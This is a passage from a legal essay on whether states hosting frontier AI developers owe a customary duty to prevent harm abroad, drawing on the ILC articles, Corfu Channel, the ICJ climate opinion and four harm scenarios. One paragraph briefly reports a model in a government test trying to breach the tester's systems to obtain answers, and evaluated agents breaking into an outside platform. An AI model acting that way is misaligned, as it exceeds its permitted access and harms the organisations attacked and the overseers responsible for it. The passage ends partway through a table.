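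Article 6 requires a state to have a licensing system, so lacking one would not exempt it from the article. States may choose what form the authorisation takes.

Article 7 requires the decision to be based on an assessment of the harm the activity could do across borders. The operator will often carry out the assessment, but the Commission presumed that the state would appoint an authority to evaluate it and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. Like the International Court of Justice in the pulp mills case, the Commission left the detailed contents to national law. At a minimum, however, the assessment must evaluate the possible effects on people, property and the environment in other states. An assessment that covered only domestic dangers would not satisfy the article, however thorough it was.

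### Telling other states and striking a balance

If the assessment indicates a risk of significant transboundary harm, article 8 requires the state to notify the states likely to be affected. It must send them the technical information behind the assessment, including its own analysis, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. If it discovers only later that another state is at risk, it must notify that state then.

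Any of the states may ask for consultations under article 9. In 1957, arbitrators in a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux held that such talks must be genuine and not "mere formalities", and the Commission adopted the same standard. But the other states have no veto, so if the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account.

Article 10 lists factors for reaching "an equitable balance of interests" in these talks:

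- the degree of risk, and the means of preventing or repairing the harm;
- the importance of the activity and its social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin, compared with the potential harm abroad;
- the risk to the environment, and the means of reducing it or restoring the environment;
- how far each side will contribute to the costs of prevention;
- whether the activity would remain economically viable after those costs, and whether there are alternatives or other places for it;
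- the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities, and those in comparable regional or international practice.

The second factor lets a state weigh the activity's benefits against the danger to foreigners. Suppose the nuclear plant described above supplies a tenth of a country's electricity. Its government could argue that this outweighs four expected deaths abroad. The International Law Commission did not rank the factors or say how to weigh electricity against lives. The fifth factor also helps the government, because the Commission thought that prevention should not cost so much that the activity becomes unviable. A neighbour that runs similar plants under lax rules will find it hard to demand strict ones.

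During the drafting, some people asked whether this balancing diluted the duty of due diligence. The International Law Commission recorded Pemmaraju's answer that the balancing merely defined the duty in a way both sides could accept, without weakening it. The text gives this some support, since the balance governs the consultations under article 9, while article 3 states the basic duty without mentioning benefits. The Commission also warned that offers to share costs should not reduce what the state of origin already has to do.

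But the answer is not entirely convincing. The Commission described article 3 as complementary to articles 9 and 10, and it is hard to decide which measures are "appropriate" without considering their cost. The safest reading is probably that article 3 sets a minimum standard of care and that states bargain over anything beyond it. Either way, the government must take the foreign deaths into account, but nothing requires it to treat them as equal to deaths at home.

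Under article 11, a state that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity puts it at risk may send the state of origin a documented request for notification. The state of origin must then notify it or explain in writing why it need not. If the explanation does not satisfy the requesting state, the two must consult. During the consultations the state of origin must, if asked, introduce feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

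Article 12 requires states to keep exchanging information while the activity is under way, and sometimes after it ends, as with nuclear waste. Article 13 comes closest to giving people abroad a say. States must tell the public likely to be affected, including people in other countries, about the activity and its dangers, and must find out what they think. Where direct contact is impractical, the information may go through the foreign government.

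Article 14 lets a state withhold information that is vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The Commission meant this exception to be narrow. A state that relies on it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of harm. In its commentary, the Commission applied the exception to articles 8, 12 and 13, and did not mention the separate duty to warn of an emergency.

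### Access to courts, emergencies and disputes

Article 15 forbids a state from discriminating by nationality, residence or place of injury when it grants access to courts or other procedures. It covers people at risk as well as those already hurt, so a foreigner could seek protection before an accident. The state may not block a lawsuit on the ground that the harm would happen outside its jurisdiction. The Commission took the idea partly from an agreement among Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, which lets people in one country challenge a polluter in another on the same terms as a local.

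Article 15 requires a state only to give equal treatment "in accordance with its legal system". If a country's own citizens cannot sue over a certain kind of accident, the article does not let foreigners sue either. A state that already requires non-residents to put up money for court costs may continue to do so. Two states can agree on a different system, but only to protect victims.

Article 16 requires the state of origin to prepare contingency plans, where appropriate with the states at risk. Article 17 requires it to notify those states of an emergency "without delay" and by the fastest means it has, and to give them all relevant and available information. Albania had failed to give such a warning in the Corfu Channel.

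Article 18 preserves states' other obligations under treaties and custom. The final article lets states in a dispute choose negotiation, arbitration, a court or some other peaceful means, because many members of the Commission opposed compulsory settlement. If the states cannot agree on a method within six months, either may insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. They need only consider its report in good faith. Fact-finding could still help a country that suspects danger but cannot inspect the site, because such commissions can usually hear witnesses and make visits.

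### Who pays: the 2006 principles

After finishing the articles, the International Law Commission returned to compensation and produced eight principles, which appear in the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006). The principles are based on the fact that accidents can happen even when a state has met its duty of prevention. The Commission intended them to have the same scope as the 2001 articles and to apply where no special regime exists. Like the articles, they are not a treaty.

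Under principle 4, each state should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims of transboundary damage, including loss of life. It should make the operator, or another suitable person or body, liable without proof of fault, and require insurance or another financial guarantee. In appropriate cases, it should also require an industry-wide fund. If these measures do not provide enough compensation, the state should ensure that more money is available, though the principle does not require that money to come from the treasury.

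Principle 6 partly fills the gap in article 15. The state must ensure that its courts and agencies have prompt, adequate and effective remedies available, and foreign victims should have remedies that meet this standard at least as well as those for people hurt by the same accident at home. A government that offered no remedies to anyone would therefore not meet principle 6, even though it treated foreigners equally.

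## Does the duty cover harm other than pollution, including harm done through software?

The International Court of Justice has applied the duty of prevention only to the environment, and the 2001 draft articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Frontier AI is software that can hurt people without polluting anything, by giving somebody instructions, breaking into a computer or moving money. Whether a host state must prevent such harm depends on how far the rule behind the pollution cases extends.

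### An environmental rule or a general one

Some lawyers read the duty narrowly, as a rule of environmental law that deals with physical effects. In *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, an interim report for the Institut de Droit International, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) describe harm prevention as the central rule of international environmental law. By "environment" they mean the Earth's water, air, land and living things, and the relationships between them, so the term does not cover a hospital's computer network. They mention that some scholars count the internet and software code among humanity's shared resources, but their project covers only areas outside any state's jurisdiction and natural systems such as the climate.

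The broad reading goes back to the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which concerned mines rather than pollution. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister and former diplomat who is studying due diligence for the International Law Commission, gives this reading some historical support in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025). Ridings traces the duty to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality and over the protection of foreigners and diplomats. Arbitrators applied it to pollution only later, in the Trail case, so on this account the environmental duty is one branch of an older and wider duty.

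A sceptic could reply that each of those older fields had its own rule. Britain and the United States set the diligence standard for the *Alabama* arbitration in an 1871 treaty, and treaties on diplomatic relations protected the embassy in Tehran. Similar duties in several fields do not prove that they all come from a single duty.

The broad reading also needs an account of which rights it protects. Ridings listed this among the questions that the recent climate opinions had left open. A state has a right to its territorial integrity, so an attack that wrecked its power stations would probably count, but it has no general right that its citizens never lose money to foreigners. In *La diligence due en droit international*, the 2024 outline for the Commission's project, Ridings described the idea behind the older case law more broadly, as protecting other states' interests as well as their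 rights. Almost any serious harm damages a state's interests, so including them would make the rule much broader.

Anyone invoking this law against a host state therefore has to weigh the detailed but narrow environmental duty against the broad duty in *Corfu Channel*, which required Albania only to warn of a danger it already knew about.

### Three harms and the word "physical"

Under the 2001 articles, both the activity and the way it causes harm must be physical, and this is easiest to test with examples.

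Suppose a laboratory in the host state accidentally releases a virus that kills people abroad. The articles clearly apply, because handling live viruses is a physical activity and the danger comes from the viruses. The deaths might also count as environmental harm under the narrow reading, since the virus spreads through air and living things, and the Court has described the environment as including human health.

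Now suppose that the laboratory belongs to a terrorist in a third country, and that the terrorist learned how to make the virus from a frontier model. The terrorist carried out the physical activity, while the developer contributed information by training the model and offering it to customers. The Commission's example of the weapons depot counts against including the developer, because the articles exclude any later use of the weapons in a war. Developers offer their models to the public, whereas the owner of a depot doesn't hand out weapons to anyone who asks. This difference is a good reason to blame the developer more, but it doesn't make the developer's activity any more physical.

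A model that disables a power grid is a harder case. Code can open circuit breakers and ruin turbines, and patients on ventilators may die, so the harm is physical. It is less clear whether the activity is. Running a model is arguably physical, because machines in a data centre send electrical signals to machines elsewhere, but a bank transfer is physical in the same sense. If that is enough, the words the Commission added as a limit exclude almost nothing.

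How the blackout comes about may also matter. If an agent the developer is running malfunctions and shuts the grid down, the accident resembles an explosion at the depot. If a customer uses the agent to attack the grid, the attack resembles the war. The articles would then cover some accidents with AI agents but not deliberate misuse. That would be an odd result for a government worried about both.

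Finally, a trading agent might wipe out the savings of a million people abroad without damaging anything physical. Savings are property, and the articles protect property, but there is no physical link between the activity and the loss. The *Corfu Channel* duty could cover the loss only if the loss infringed a right of the foreign state, as it might if the agent emptied the central bank's accounts.

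The Commission finished its text in 2001, however, and customary law can develop beyond it. The Court had a chance to say how far the law had developed when it gave its opinion on climate change.

### What the Court decided in July 2025

The states that took part in the climate proceedings generally agreed that custom obliges them to prevent significant harm to the environment. They disagreed about whether this duty extends to climate change, as the Court recorded in paragraph 133 of its opinion. Most participants thought it did, relying among other things on the general nature of the no-harm principle in *Corfu Channel*. Others thought the duty covered only direct harm across a border, such as smoke drifting from one country into the next, and that climate change was different because it is global and builds up from many sources.

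In paragraph 134 the Court said that the duty is not limited to direct cross-border harm. This is useful by analogy for frontier AI, where the route from developer to victim is often indirect. An engineer in California may train a model that a customer in Lagos uses, through a server in Ireland, to attack a hospital in Manila. After the opinion, a host state would find it harder to argue that a duty of this kind applies only between neighbours.

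But the Court based its conclusion on its own 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had already extended states' responsibility for the environment to areas beyond national control. Most participants had instead relied on the general nature of the no-harm principle, the argument that would help most with AI. The Court did describe the environmental duty as derived from that principle, which suggests that the principle is wider than the duty. But its new conclusion concerns only the environment, and it has never made a comparable statement about computer networks.

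The Court's silence on other kinds of harm is not evidence against a general rule, because the General Assembly had asked about the climate and the Court said it would discuss only the law most directly relevant to that question. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a lecture at Cambridge, Ridings (2026) asked whether the Court had allowed for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had limited diligence to a standard for judging other duties. Ridings observed that the Court had not expressly said whether a broader duty covers harm outside the environment.

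The opinion does show how readily the Court will extend an accepted rule. The Court applied the harm-prevention rule to the climate even though, as Brunnée notes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, all of its earlier judgments on harm prevention arose from environmental disputes between particular states, and several states had opposed the extension. Two years before the opinion, Brunnée and Schrijver had also found little concrete state practice on protecting areas beyond national jurisdiction, apart from abstract endorsements in resolutions and treaty preambles.

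A lawyer could therefore argue that the absence of state practice on AI does not rule out a duty, provided that states already accept the general rule. But the Court was extending the rule from one part of the environment to another, and governments had been declaring their responsibility for the environment since 1972. The Court would have to extend the rule beyond the environment to cover a power grid disabled by code.

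### Cyber operations as a precedent

States have discussed for more than a decade whether they must stop people from using their territory to attack other countries' computers. These discussions are the closest precedent for harm done through AI, and they will sometimes cover it directly, since people can use AI models to carry out such attacks.

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed by consensus on a voluntary norm. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that under this norm states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used" to commit "internationally wrongful acts" with information and communications technologies. The wording closely follows *Corfu Channel* but uses "should" instead of stating an obligation.

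A second group explained in 2021 that a state has the knowledge the norm requires if it is aware of the wrongful act or has been notified of it in good faith. The state should then take appropriate steps that are reasonably available and feasible to detect, investigate and stop the activity. It need not monitor everything on the networks in its territory.

Applied to frontier AI, the norm would help mainly once an attack was under way. If the Philippines told the United States that an AI agent running on servers in California was shutting down Philippine hospitals, the United States should take feasible steps to stop the agent. But under the norm, the United States has nothing to do until it is notified. The norm doesn't call for anyone to test the model before release or to warn other governments about what it can do. The environmental duty would add both.

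The phrase "internationally wrongful acts" is also difficult to apply, because ordinarily only states can commit such acts. The 2021 experts extended the norm to non-state actors without fully explaining how a criminal gang could commit one. An accident fits the phrase even less well, because nobody intends an attack.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by a group of experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, addresses some of these gaps. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. If a private group carries out the operation, the experts ask whether it would have been unlawful had the territorial state done the same. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end the operation.

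The experts did not require physical damage. They thought interference with critical infrastructure, or a major effect on the economy, could be serious enough. Their rule could therefore cover the disabled grid, and perhaps the lost savings if the loss was large enough and infringed a right of the foreign state. However, "serious" is a higher threshold than the "significant" harm of the 2001 articles, and the experts declined to find a general duty to take preventive measures. The manual also reflects the experts' view of the law and does not bind any government.

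### Which states accept a binding duty?

Governments disagree about whether the norm restates an existing legal duty, and the main host states for frontier AI are on different sides.

**France's** defence ministry treated diligence as a customary obligation in a 2019 paper on international law in cyberspace. Under that obligation, France must ensure that nobody uses its territory for internationally wrongful acts against other states.

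The United States told the UN expert group in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed to show that due diligence was a general obligation under international law.

The United Kingdom won the *Corfu Channel* case, but it was also sceptical in its 2021 statement on cyberspace. It argued that states' description of the 2015 text as a non-binding norm showed there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace.

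**China** has been less explicit than the other three about whether customary international law binds it here, though its experts joined the consensus in both 2015 and 2021. Its government also bases much of its cyber policy on sovereignty, from which Max Huber derived the duty to protect other states' rights.

Beyond the host states, the Netherlands, Japan and the African Union have endorsed a binding duty. The Dutch government added in 2019 that the harm need not include physical damage. Israel and New Zealand have said they are not convinced that the duty is binding.

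The British and American objections have different implications for AI. Britain looked for state practice specific to cyberspace. Coco and Dias argued in 2021 that this is a mistake, because general duties to protect other states cover new technology from the start. The Court reasoned similarly in 1996, when it held that the laws of war applied to nuclear weapons although the main rules were older than the weapons. If Coco and Dias are right, the general duties already cover AI, without any custom specific to it. Their argument does not answer the American objection, because the United States denies that practice has established any general obligation.

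Supporters of a binding duty have not been able to get it into texts that need everyone's agreement. Near the end of a five-year UN working group on cyber security, Digital Watch reported that the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft report did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence. According to a United Nations transcript, Switzerland later spoke in the UN's new cyber security forum for 33 states, including France but not the United States, the United Kingdom or China, and called for more work on how international law applies in cyberspace.

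The broad reading is still arguable despite these disputes. Many governments now use the *Corfu Channel* formula in their legal positions on cyberspace, and Ridings sees this as a revival of diligence in its original form, as a standalone duty. But custom requires general practice, and two of the states with the most to lose from a duty on states that host AI developers have said they don't see such practice.

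### The International Law Commission returns to the subject

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles left these questions open. In 2025 the Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur. The first report, dated 4 March 2026, is mostly a survey. It covers material from the late nineteenth century to the present and identifies issues for later reports, according to the Commission's guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law*. UNIDIR reports that Ridings proposes to look for elements common to diligence in general and in special fields, potentially including information technology.

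When the Commission debated the report in July, one member, Mario Oyarzábal, was worried that lawyers use the no-harm rule, the prevention principle and due diligence interchangeably. The *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* (2026) proposes treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the prevention principle as its elaboration in environmental law, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied. The requirement for an environmental impact assessment and the threshold of significant harm would belong to the prevention principle.

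Oyarzábal's framing is a sensible way to tidy up the case law, but it would not extend the whole environmental duty to AI. A state hosting a model would owe other countries some duty under the no-harm rule if the model threatened their rights. But the duty to study the danger in advance would remain limited to environmental harm unless someone could show that states accept a similar duty for AI. The standard of care for other kinds of harm is also unclear, because Oyarzábal uses diligence to judge compliance with the prevention principle specifically.

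Several states had argued for a broader duty during the climate proceedings. In Oyarzábal's summary of their position, diligence would be an independent duty that extends beyond environmental harm, does not require the harm to be significant, and fully absorbs the prevention principle. Such a duty would cover all three harms tested above, including the financial loss, if it protected interests as well as rights. Oyarzábal did not reject this position, but thought the Commission would have to explain how the duty related to the 2001 articles without undermining them.

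Oyarzábal was more cautious about method. Environmental law has the most detailed practice on diligence, but Oyarzábal warned that copying its rules into other fields could distort them. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already abandoned the subject because it could not find a workable way to compare fields. The warning applies with some force to AI, because testers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all, whereas a river authority can measure the sediment coming from a road. A rule written for roads may therefore give a government little guidance on AI.

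The debate favoured the broad reading on one point. Oyarzábal thought that a strictly territorial idea of diligence fits cyberspace badly, and cited a 2025 resolution of the Institut de Droit International that linked diligence to sovereignty without mentioning territory or boundaries. A duty of that kind could be based on a company's control over its model, even when the computers were in another country. The resolution may persuade judges, but it is the work of a learned society and not state practice.

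The International Law Commission adopted its annual report on 30 July 2026 and issued the final version in September. The UN General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee began considering the Commission's work on 26 October, according to the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*. The topic remains at an early stage.

Meanwhile, governments can influence the result. According to Penelope Ridings's website, under *International Law Commission*, states have been asked for examples of their practice for use in the second report. A government that believes it must protect people abroad from frontier AI could send in its AI legislation and explain that it passed the law partly for this reason. Governments that disagree could also say so.

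### Have states accepted a duty about AI itself?

States' many declarations about AI contain very little about a legal duty to prevent harm in other countries. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and one by China. The American resolution calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The Chinese resolution is mainly about helping poorer countries develop and use AI. Neither sets out a duty for states to protect people abroad from the companies they host.

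Two initiatives from November 2026 come closer to the subject. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts resemble the emergency notice that article 17 of the 2001 articles requires, but the signatories set no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed.

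Later that month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

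One can read these texts as evidence that no duty exists yet. A government that thought the law already required states to disclose dangerous incidents would have less reason to ask others to agree to do so. Britain's argument about the 2015 cyber norm would also apply here: states that choose voluntary language probably don't think they are restating the law.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because states often make new commitments on matters that custom already covers. They adopted the Paris Agreement while the customary duty to prevent environmental harm was in force, and Brunnée points out that the Court rejected the argument that the climate treaties had displaced that duty. We cannot tell from a promise to share alerts alone whether it puts an existing obligation into practice or is a first step towards one.

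National AI laws are ambiguous for a similar reason. They are state practice, but a legislature may regulate developers to protect its own voters or reassure investors, without believing that international law requires it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to treat states' habit of not prosecuting foreign sailors as custom without proof that they felt obliged to abstain. The same caution applies when states act. A law that requires safety tests is evidence of a belief in a duty to other countries only if something in its text or history connects the tests with that duty.

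The declarations on AI therefore give little support to either side, and the case for a duty has to rest on the general rule. Whether a state can exempt itself from that rule depends partly on when it formed. Under the persistent objector doctrine, a customary rule does not bind a state that openly and consistently opposed it while it was forming, but a state that first objects after the rule has formed is still bound. If *Corfu Channel* stated a general custom in 1949, the American position of 2021 came too late to exempt the United States. If a general duty covering software is only now emerging, the United States has a good chance of remaining exempt, as would any other host state that objected in time and kept objecting.

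A dispute would provide better evidence. If Kenya invoked the no-harm rule in a protest to the United States about a dangerous model, the United States might reply that it had taken reasonable care, which would imply that it owed some care, or that the rule did not apply, which would clearly deny the duty. The drafters of the Manchester Compact could also settle part of the matter more easily by including a sentence recalling that states already have a duty not to let anyone use their territory to harm others. Governments that signed it would then find it hard to deny that they had accepted such a duty for AI.

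## When would hosting an AI developer trigger the duty?

Lawyers still dispute whether the duty covers harm done through software. Even if it does, a state would not break it merely by hosting a frontier developer. The judgments and the 2001 draft articles suggest five conditions. The activity must take place in the state's territory or under its jurisdiction, and it must carry a risk of significant harm abroad. The state must know of the risk or have reason to know of it. It must also have a real capacity to prevent the harm, and there must be a sufficient causal link between the activity and the harm.

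Four scenarios show how these conditions might work for frontier AI:

- The pathogen: a developer serves a model from the host state, and a user abroad gets its help to make a deadly virus.
- The hospital attack: AI agents running in a data centre in the host state disable hospital computers abroad.
- The open weights: a developer in the host state publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, and people elsewhere modify the model and use it to do harm.
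- The runaway system: a developer loses control of an AI system, and people all over the world suffer the effects.

### Where does the activity take place?

An AI model may be developed, hosted and used in several countries before it harms anyone. Engineers in San Francisco might design a model, train it in a data centre in Abu Dhabi and offer it from servers in Ireland to a customer in Lagos, who uses it to harm people in Manila. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, thinks this spread across jurisdictions is one reason AI fits badly into a body of law built around identifiable actors.

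The International Law Commission's draft articles, *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), deal with part of the problem. They define a state of origin as one in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, people plan or carry out the activity. Because planning counts, the United States would be a state of origin even if all the training took place in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates and Ireland would be states of origin too. Where several states have jurisdiction over an activity, the Commission expected each to comply, jointly when appropriate.

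The Commission also wrote that territorial jurisdiction prevails when claims to jurisdiction compete. The American government might therefore argue that the Emirates alone must answer for the training. I expect that argument to fail, because the engineers' work in San Francisco is itself an activity on American territory. The argument would be stronger for a state whose only connection with the model was the company's registration there.

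All four scenarios meet the territorial condition, though the open-weights scenario meets it only in part, because the developer trains and publishes the model in the host state but the modification and harmful use happen elsewhere. The host state would have to answer for allowing the release. The country where the user lives would have its own duty to control that user.

### How much risk is enough?

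In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that the duty to prevent environmental harm arises only if there is a risk of significant harm. The court could call the climate risk "indisputably established" because the UN's climate science panel had confirmed it. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, examines a newer technology, reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet. Some of the scholars Sulyok cites consider the danger of suddenly stopping this foreseeable, again because the panel has expressed high confidence about it. AI experts agree much less about the worst outcomes of AI.

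Their disagreement may matter less than it seems, because the articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm. Suppose the runaway system could kill 10 million people outside the host state. A sceptic's estimate of a one in 100,000 chance over ten years gives an expected toll of 100 deaths abroad, and a worried researcher's estimate of one in 100 gives 100,000. The hypothetical chemical works described earlier had an expected toll of four. The runaway system's expected toll would fall to four if the chance were one in 2.5 million.

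The Commission's test offers some protection against invented disasters, which partly meets the sceptic's possible objection that anyone can imagine one big enough to outweigh a tiny probability. A risk counts only if a properly informed observer would recognise it, so somebody has to describe how the disaster could happen and give evidence that it might. This is easier for pathogens and hospital attacks, because governments and terrorists have used disease as a weapon and criminals have repeatedly shut down hospital computers. No loss of control over an AI system has had worldwide effects, so the evidence for that scenario comes from tests and smaller incidents. The Court's view that due diligence includes precautionary measures where necessary helps to make up for this gap in the evidence, but some evidence is still needed.

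For the pathogen, the relevant risk is the risk that AI adds. Suppose the chance that terrorists will release a virus that kills a million people is 10 in 10,000 over ten years, and access to a frontier model raises it to 12 in 10,000. The model adds a 2 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, or 200 expected deaths. That is well above the toll from the chemical works, although most of the danger would exist without AI.

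The same reasoning makes open-weight releases hard to judge in general. A release adds almost no risk if people can already download an equally capable model, but it could add a great deal if the new model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can, and nobody can reverse the release.

### What do host governments know?

Albania knew that there were mines in a particular strait, whereas a government that hosts an AI developer will usually know only in general terms that models of a certain kind could help people do serious harm.

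The *Corfu Channel* judgment established that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew what was happening there. But the duty can arise without actual knowledge. The Government of Ireland accepts that it can be enough if a state "ought to have been aware", and its position matters because many American technology companies serve Europe from Ireland. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court held that Serbia's duty to act began when it learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

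Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, think the *Corfu Channel* version of the rule requires a state to have enough government machinery to learn of threats, but not to go looking for them. They say the other version, the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, may require more active vigilance because it covers low-probability disasters. Oyarzábal adds that better technology raises the standard for what a state should know. On that view, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, which have some of the world's best AI researchers, would have less excuse for ignorance than other states.

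Warnings have accumulated quickly since 2025, and several came from the developers. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

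Governments have said much the same. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers the spread of knowledge about such weapons and the loss of human control over AI. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

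The latest International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for policymakers, followed in 2026. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a law firm's commentary on the report, Cumming warns businesses that current safeguards do not reliably prevent harm. The Five Eyes governments issued their warning about AI-enabled attacks in April 2026.

There have also been real incidents. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit, reports that state-sponsored groups began using AI tools for autonomous cyber espionage in late 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* mentions Anthropic's disclosure that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude against American government systems. It also describes a British government test in which a model tried to breach the testing institute's systems to find the answers to an impossible task. In July 2026, AI agents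 that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A host government can therefore hardly claim that an attack by a developer's agents on an outside organisation is unforeseeable.

Some of these sources have an interest in making AI sound powerful, since a developer's warnings also advertise its product and campaigners want new laws. But the condition depends on whether the government had good reason to look into the danger, and a warning can supply that reason even if it turns out to be exaggerated. I think that from 2025 onwards the main host states could not credibly deny knowing about the risks of pathogens and cyberattacks. They could still say that the evidence on runaway systems was unsettled.

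A government may know much less about any particular model. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover and understand the risks. If a developer finds a dangerous ability and tells nobody, officials may not hear of it until someone uses it. Their ignorance might excuse the state under the *Corfu Channel* duty. It is a weaker excuse under the duty of prevention, since Costa Rica lost the case over its road because it had not assessed the risk in advance.

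How much the state must know also depends on what it is expected to do. General knowledge that AI agents can attack hospitals may be enough to require precautions, but to stop a particular attack, officials need notice of it or some sign that it is under way.

### Can the host state prevent the harm?

UNIDIR describes this condition as power over the source of the risk, together with a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce the harm. Coco and de Souza Dias think a state's capacity both triggers and limits the duty, so a state that can do more must do more. They also think every state must first set up the minimum government machinery that is reasonable in its circumstances. Otherwise, a government could escape the duty by never creating a regulator.

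Host states have a lot of power over models that run on a company's own servers, because they can require the developer to refuse a request for help with a virus or to close the user's account. For the hospital attack, the state can also act through the data centre. Luo (2026), who studies how governments could meet their diligence obligations by regulating infrastructure, notes that cloud and computing providers can identify customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and restrict access in defined cases. A state could therefore intervene even if the developer were in another country.

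With open weights, nearly all of that power disappears on the day of release. Before then, the host government could forbid publication or require more tests. Afterwards, neither the government nor the developer can recall downloaded copies. A court would therefore have to judge the state mainly by what it could have done before the release. For the runaway system, the court would likewise have to look mainly at what the state could have done before the developer lost control, because the developer may be unable to shut the system down afterwards.

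The Court held in 2007 that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed to prevent genocide, partly because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. This reasoning may well apply outside genocide, since the climate opinion takes its test of reasonably available means from the same judgment. If it does, a host government could not excuse inaction by arguing that restraint is futile because a user whom an American company turns away can go to a Chinese one. Still, it is reasonable to expect less of a government when its measures would move customers to a foreign supplier without making anyone safer.

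### Does a criminal user break the link?

Before an accident, a foreseeable way in which the activity could lead to harm is enough to establish a causal link. A state seeking compensation afterward must show more, namely a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" in the words of the Court's climate opinion, according to SDG News' *UN’s Top Court Warns States Face Legal Consequences for Climate Harm*.

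In the pathogen example, the model raised the chance of an attack from 10 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If an attack then happened and nobody knew how the terrorists had prepared it, the chance that the model had made the difference would be only two in 12, or one in six. The developer's records of the terrorists' prompts and the model's outputs might settle the matter. Without those records, the host state could have had a duty to prevent the attack and still not have to pay for it.

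A state might breach the rule even if no damage occurs. Sulyok finds no judgment yet that enforces the duty to prevent harm when no material harm has occurred, but argues that the duty still binds states. The ruling on Costa Rica's road comes close, because the Court found a breach of the duty to assess even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

The harder objection is that the terrorist, not the developer, chose to kill people. The 2001 articles partly support this objection, because they exclude harm that follows from "an intervening policy decision", such as using stored weapons in a war. A terrorist's plan interrupts the physical link between the developer's activity and the harm in much the same way, although it is not a government policy.

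However, cases under the broader no-harm rule commonly involve wrongdoing by someone other than the state. Unknown people laid the mines in the Corfu Channel, and militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Both groups acted on the territory of the state that the Court held responsible, whereas the user in the pathogen scenario is abroad.

The *Alabama* is a closer precedent. The ship left England without guns in July 1862 and took them on board near the Azores. Britain had to pay for damage that the ship then did far away, which is rather like the harm from a model that someone modifies after its release. But the comparison is limited because a treaty had fixed the standard of diligence for the arbitration, the builders had designed the ship for war, and the American minister in London had warned the British government about that particular ship. The precedent therefore gives much stronger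 support for a duty over a model that tests have shown to be dangerous than for a duty over every model that someone might misuse.

Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, examines AI tools that states use in their own cyber operations. Marques argues that a state which fails to guard against well-known ways of manipulating AI models cannot claim that such an attack was unforeseeable, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain. If this reasoning extends to private developers, the host state would still have its duty when a user gets around a model's safeguards by a familiar method. The same would apply when someone removes the safeguards from an open model, because developers know that people do this.

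### How do the four scenarios come out?

The table applies each condition to each scenario, on the assumption that the rule reaches AI.

| Condition | The pathogen | The hospital attack | The open weights | The runaway system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in the host state | Met | Met | Met for training and release | Met |
| Risk of significant harm abroad | Met if the model gives real extra help | Met | Depends on what the model adds to those already available | Probably met, but experts dispute the probability |
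| Knowledge | Met since about 2025 | Met for the general risk; stopping a particular attack requires notice or warning signs | Met if tests show dangerous abilities, or if the state should have had them done | Arguable, with better evidence since 2026 |
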